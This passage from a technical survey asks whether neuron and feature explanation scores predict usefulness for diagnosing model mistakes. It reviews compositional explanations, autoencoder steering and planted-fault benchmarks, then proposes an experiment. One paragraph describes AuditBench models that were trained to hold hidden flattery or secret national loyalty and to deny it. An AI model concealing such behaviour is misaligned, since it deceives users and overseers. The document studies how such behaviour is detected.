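The repairs in the previous section showed that labels can help, but they barely used explanation scores. Two studies compare scores with an outcome. One uses how often a model was right when each neuron fired, and the other uses how well sets of learned features steered a model. Neither outcome is usefulness for diagnosing mistakes, but both are closer to it than another test of whether a label fits its neuron.

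### Neuron scores and the model's accuracy

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by letting a label combine several concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Network Dissection had labeled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A combination of ten concepts, including baseball fields and tennis courts but excluding football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. The neuron apparently detects sports fields in general.

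Their program built each label by adding one concept at a time and keeping the ten best combinations at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that such a search can miss the best combination, so a low score may be partly due to the search.

For each neuron, Mu and Andreas computed the model's accuracy on the inputs that made the neuron fire. In two models, they correlated this accuracy with the neuron's IoU.

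| | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognise the kind of place in a picture | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither |
| Neurons | 512 in the last convolutional layer | Those in a layer of 1,024 that fired on at least 500 of 10,000 sentence pairs |
| Concepts available for labels | Scenes, objects, parts and colours | Single words, parts of speech, and the overlap in words between the sentences |
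| Most concepts per label | 10 | 3 |
| Correlation between IoU and accuracy | 0.31 | −0.60 |

The image model was more accurate when its well-explained neurons were firing, and the reverse was true of the language model. Mu and Andreas attribute this difference to the concepts available for the labels. A bed is good evidence that a picture shows a bedroom, but no single word is enough to determine whether one sentence follows from another. If a simple rule about words describes a neuron in the language model well, the model is probably using that neuron as a shortcut.

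An engineer looking for mistakes should therefore start with the highest-scoring neurons in this language model but the lowest-scoring ones in the image model. Even then, IoU accounts for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy between neurons in the image model (0.31²) and 36% in the language model. She also can't tell in advance whether high or low scores will go with lower accuracy in her own model. To find out, she would need test inputs with correct answers, and with those she could compute the model's accuracy for each neuron directly, without the score.

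As with the hallucination neurons, a neuron's link with mistakes doesn't show that it caused them, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating their labels as causal proof.

How often a neuron fires may also affect the correlation in the language model. If a neuron fires on half of all inputs, a label that matches every input has an IoU of 0.5. Of the example neurons that Mu and Andreas describe for this model, the one with the highest IoU (0.586) has a function they call unclear. Its label means roughly that the first sentence contains a noun and the second doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which is true of a great many sentence pairs. Comparing neurons that fire about equally often would show how much of the −0.60 correlation remains.

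This problem is largely absent in the image model, because each neuron's threshold marks the same share of pixels. But the threshold limits the result to the strongest 0.5% of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, criticise the original method for ignoring weaker activations and extend it to include them.

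Later research on neuron scores has mostly addressed questions other than usefulness. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether the scores are valid. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six ways of ranking neurons for a concept and rated each by how well it agreed with the others. Methods can agree on which neurons respond to verbs even if none of those neurons is involved in a mistake.

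### Mistakes built from the labels

Mu and Andreas also used labels to predict mistakes. One neuron in the language model fired when the second sentence of a pair contained "nobody", and its output weights favoured the answer "contradicts". They took a pair that the model got right, "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and "The ladies are cooking", and changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The model switched from "follows" to "contradicts", although the correct answer was now "neither".

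In the image model, a neuron for water that isn't blue contributed to the answer "swimming hole". Turning the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in this model and several others trained on the same pictures, so the fault probably comes from the training data. Pasting an igloo into a corridor produced the answer "clean room" only in the original model.

The four language-model neurons behind these examples had IoUs of 0.15, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.47, so a modest score was enough to build a mistake. But Mu and Andreas chose the examples by hand and report no success rate, so the examples don't show whether higher scores make success more likely. Trying the same number of edits for neurons across the whole range of scores would test this.

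The labels may not have been necessary for the "nobody" example either. Earlier researchers had found that "nobody" and "sleeping" were the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in the same collection of sentences. Anyone who had read their word counts could have tried the same edit without examining any neurons.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 autoencoders

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 1,000 learned features and used the labels to predict which passages would activate them. The autoencoder's interpretability score was the share of correct predictions.

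The researchers then steered the model with 100 of those features. A judge gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the labelled concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it was low or zero when the text expressed the concept but was gibberish.

To compare the two scores, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which without ties is

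τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Part of this association may come from sparsity. Among autoencoders of equal sparsity, the average correlation fell to 0.17, with an interval that included zero. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active features per token, and −0.22 for those with about 520, though the negative correlation could easily be due to chance. Interpretability scores would therefore be little help in choosing between two autoencoders with many active features.

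Wang and colleagues next kept only the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This at least doubled the average steering score for every model, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma-2-2B. Some of that increase must come from trying several subsets of features for each autoencoder and keeping the best. The correlation between interpretability and the gain from this selection was −0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07.

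The researchers conclude that the link between interpretability and utility disappears among the most effective features. But they measured the percentage gain over each autoencoder's starting score, not its steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises a more interpretable autoencoder's score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one's from 0.10 to 0.30. The second has the larger percentage gain, 200% against 100%, but the first is still better for steering. The −0.07 result shows only that interpretability doesn't predict the percentage gain from selection.

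This study differs from the engineer's problem in that it compares whole autoencoders, while she wants to choose between neurons in one model. It also measures steering, not diagnosis. As the full-stop neuron illustrated, a unit can steer text strongly without explaining a mistake. And if a neuron is too weak to steer anything, she might still learn from its label which inputs are causing trouble.

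### Fit on average and fit on the mistakes

An explanation score averages over many inputs, and a reasonably good model makes mistakes on few of them. Suppose a model gets 9,900 of 10,000 inputs right and 100 wrong. A label's prediction of whether its neuron fires is correct for 9,850 of the 9,900 and for 20 of the 100 failures. The label is then right on 98.7% of all inputs, but on only 20% of the failures, which are the inputs an engineer diagnosing mistakes needs it for.

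In general, if e is the model's error rate,

overall fit = (1 − e) × fit on correct inputs + e × fit on mistakes

When e is 1%, the label's fit on mistakes can change its overall fit by at most one percentage point. In the example, the overall fit would be 98.5% if the label were wrong on every mistake and 99.5% if it were right on all of them.

The problem remains with a better measure. Suppose the label "dog" matches 1,000 of the correctly handled pictures, and its neuron fires on 975 of those and on 25 pictures of other things. The neuron also fires on 80 of the failures, all pictures of mops that the model classifies as dogs. None of the failures shows a dog. The label then has an F1 score of 0.94 and a yes/no correlation of 0.93 with the neuron's firing, even though it is wrong for all 80 mop pictures.

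Labels may fail more often on inputs the model gets wrong, because the same confusion can cause both problems. If the classifier relies on a polysemantic neuron whose label names only one of its concepts, one would expect mistakes on inputs that contain the unnamed concept. The engineer could check for this by comparing how well each label fits on failures and on similar inputs that the model handles correctly. A label that fits only the correctly handled inputs may help her find the neuron behind the mistakes. She would need a fair number of failures, though, because even with 100 of them, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

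A high-scoring label can also reveal a fault instead of hiding it. Suppose a neuron in the waterbird classifier is labeled "water" and fires on every picture with water in it, including the pictures of landbirds by a lake that the classifier gets wrong. The label is right on every picture, so it exposes the classifier's mistaken association between water and waterbirds. The "nobody" neuron is a less perfect example from a real model.

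*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, includes a test for such suspicions. It selects examples that contain the suspected cue but have a different correct answer from the one the cue suggests. If the model gives the suggested answer more often on these than on examples without the cue, it probably relies on the cue. For "nobody", the engineer would collect pairs of sentences that contain the word but don't contradict each other, and count how often the model answers "contradicts".

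### What planted faults have shown

To check a diagnosis, researchers need to know what is actually wrong with the model, so they often introduce the fault themselves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on images that showed all the birds in front of sky and all the dogs in front of bamboo. The classifier could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when no animal was present, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

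In one study, 54 people saw heat maps of the parts of each picture that mattered to the classifier. The maps correctly highlighted the background, and most participants noticed that the highlighted part was not what they expected, but some still recommended the classifier for sale. When the classifier had been trained on mislabelled pictures, participants rejected it mainly because of its wrong answers, not the maps.

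Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who do not know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a spurious cue, and ran a study with 200 participants and a control condition without explanations. None of the three kinds of explanation helped participants who had not heard about possible cues. Among those who had, only a method that tests for a named concept helped, and only when the cue was visible. The study did not test neuron labels, which might do better because they can suggest a concept nobody had thought of. But it shows that telling participants about possible cues can make a method look more useful than it would be if the cue were unknown.

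Newer benchmarks use language models and include learned features with labels. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. An automated investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the results for models that had not learned to explain their decisions. The last column measures how well the investigator identified the facts that the rule used.

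| Tool | Decisions predicted correctly | F1 for the facts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Labelled features | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 78.4% |

The labelled features did not make the predictions more accurate. A separate analysis found that signals from the autoencoder distinguished relevant facts from irrelevant ones no better than guessing. These signals mostly reflected what the input was about, whereas gradients reflected what the model did with it. But the autoencoders were existing ones built for the original model, so they may have had no features for the planted rules.

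The planted faults in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) were behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models that had also learned not to admit to them. An investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, while one with a helper that generated varied prompts identified it in up to 58.0%. Labelled features gave little benefit. Tools that produced good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the investigator, who might fail to use the tool, recognise the useful part of its output, or turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

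Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted, including mistakes, in *Would this change your answer?*. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30. An automated predictor read the original conversation and judged whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Giving it the labels of the features active at up to 32 tokens per request did not improve its predictions. Labels and similar descriptions sometimes supplied the missing clue, but they misled the predictor or left out the relevant fact often enough to cancel the benefit.

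This is unusually direct evidence about diagnosis, and it is discouraging for labels of learned features. It doesn't show whether neuron labels would do better. None of these benchmarks compared high-scoring labels with low-scoring ones, so the average could also hide a benefit from the highest-scoring labels.

### A study that would answer the question

A suitable experiment could apply most of these methods to neurons. Researchers would train several dozen image classifiers, some without a planted cue and the rest each with a different one.

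1. *Check the fault.* In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal only if this happened less than 10% of the time. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) adds that the cue should look natural. The check matters, since *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven showed their planted behaviour clearly enough.
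2. *Label and score the neurons.* This has to happen after training on the cue, because that training can change what a neuron detects. The sample should cover the whole range of scores, unlike Huang and colleagues' sample, whose narrow range made their correlation of −0.1 hard to interpret. The researchers would keep each label fixed, score it several times on fresh pictures, and record its fit on the failures separately.
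3. *Measure the causal effect on failing inputs.* For each misclassified picture, they would give the neuron the activation it has on the same picture without the cue, and record how far this moves the model towards the correct answer.
4. *Give the labels to investigators.* For each neuron, some investigators would see the real label, some a label from another neuron and some no label. All would see the same sample of failures and predict which new pictures the classifier will get wrong. Nobody would see the scores, since people might simply trust the labels with high ones.

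A neuron's usefulness would then be

usefulness = prediction accuracy with its real label − prediction accuracy with no label

If the shuffled labels help as much as the real ones, the benefit comes from having labels to read rather than from their content. Each investigator should see a given classifier only once, because an investigator who has found the cue will remember it.

Another group would work without labels, using either a list of the neurons most active on errors or gradients. That comparison shows whether labels are worth producing. The researchers should also include randomly chosen neurons. Fan and colleagues found that a classifier could recognise parts of speech with 81% accuracy from 30 random neurons and 92% from 100, so an impressive result may be weak evidence that the particular neurons used matter.

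The main result would be the correlation between score and usefulness across neurons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 3

independent neurons. For a correlation of 0.2, that is 194. Noise raises the number quickly. If the scores and the measure of usefulness each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1, and the study needs 783 neurons.

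Neurons from the same classifier are not independent, since they share a fault and perhaps a general level of interpretability. With m neurons per classifier, the required number grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1) × ρₛ × ρᵤ

where ρₛ and ρᵤ are the shares of the variation in scores and in usefulness that lie between classifiers. With 20 neurons from each, a ρₛ of 0.2 and a ρᵤ of 0.5, the factor is 2.9, so 194 neurons become 563, from 29 classifiers. Human investigators would make this expensive, but automated ones can handle the numbers. Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

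The engineer would also want the correlation among neurons that affect the failures, because labels for other neurons can't help her much in finding the cause. Each classifier may have only a few such neurons, so the researchers should use the measurements from the third step to include more of them in the sample. The comparison of labels with the error-based list should then use a separate random sample, because selecting neurons this way would already narrow the search to relevant ones, which is part of what the labels are supposed to do.

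Success on planted faults might not carry over to real ones. Karvonen and colleagues chose their tools because each had helped investigators find planted behaviours in earlier work, but none helped with natural ones. A second round should therefore use mistakes that nobody planted. The right diagnosis would be unknown, but the researchers could still edit the inputs, as Karvonen and colleagues did, and check whether investigators with high-scoring labels are better at predicting which edits remove the mistake.
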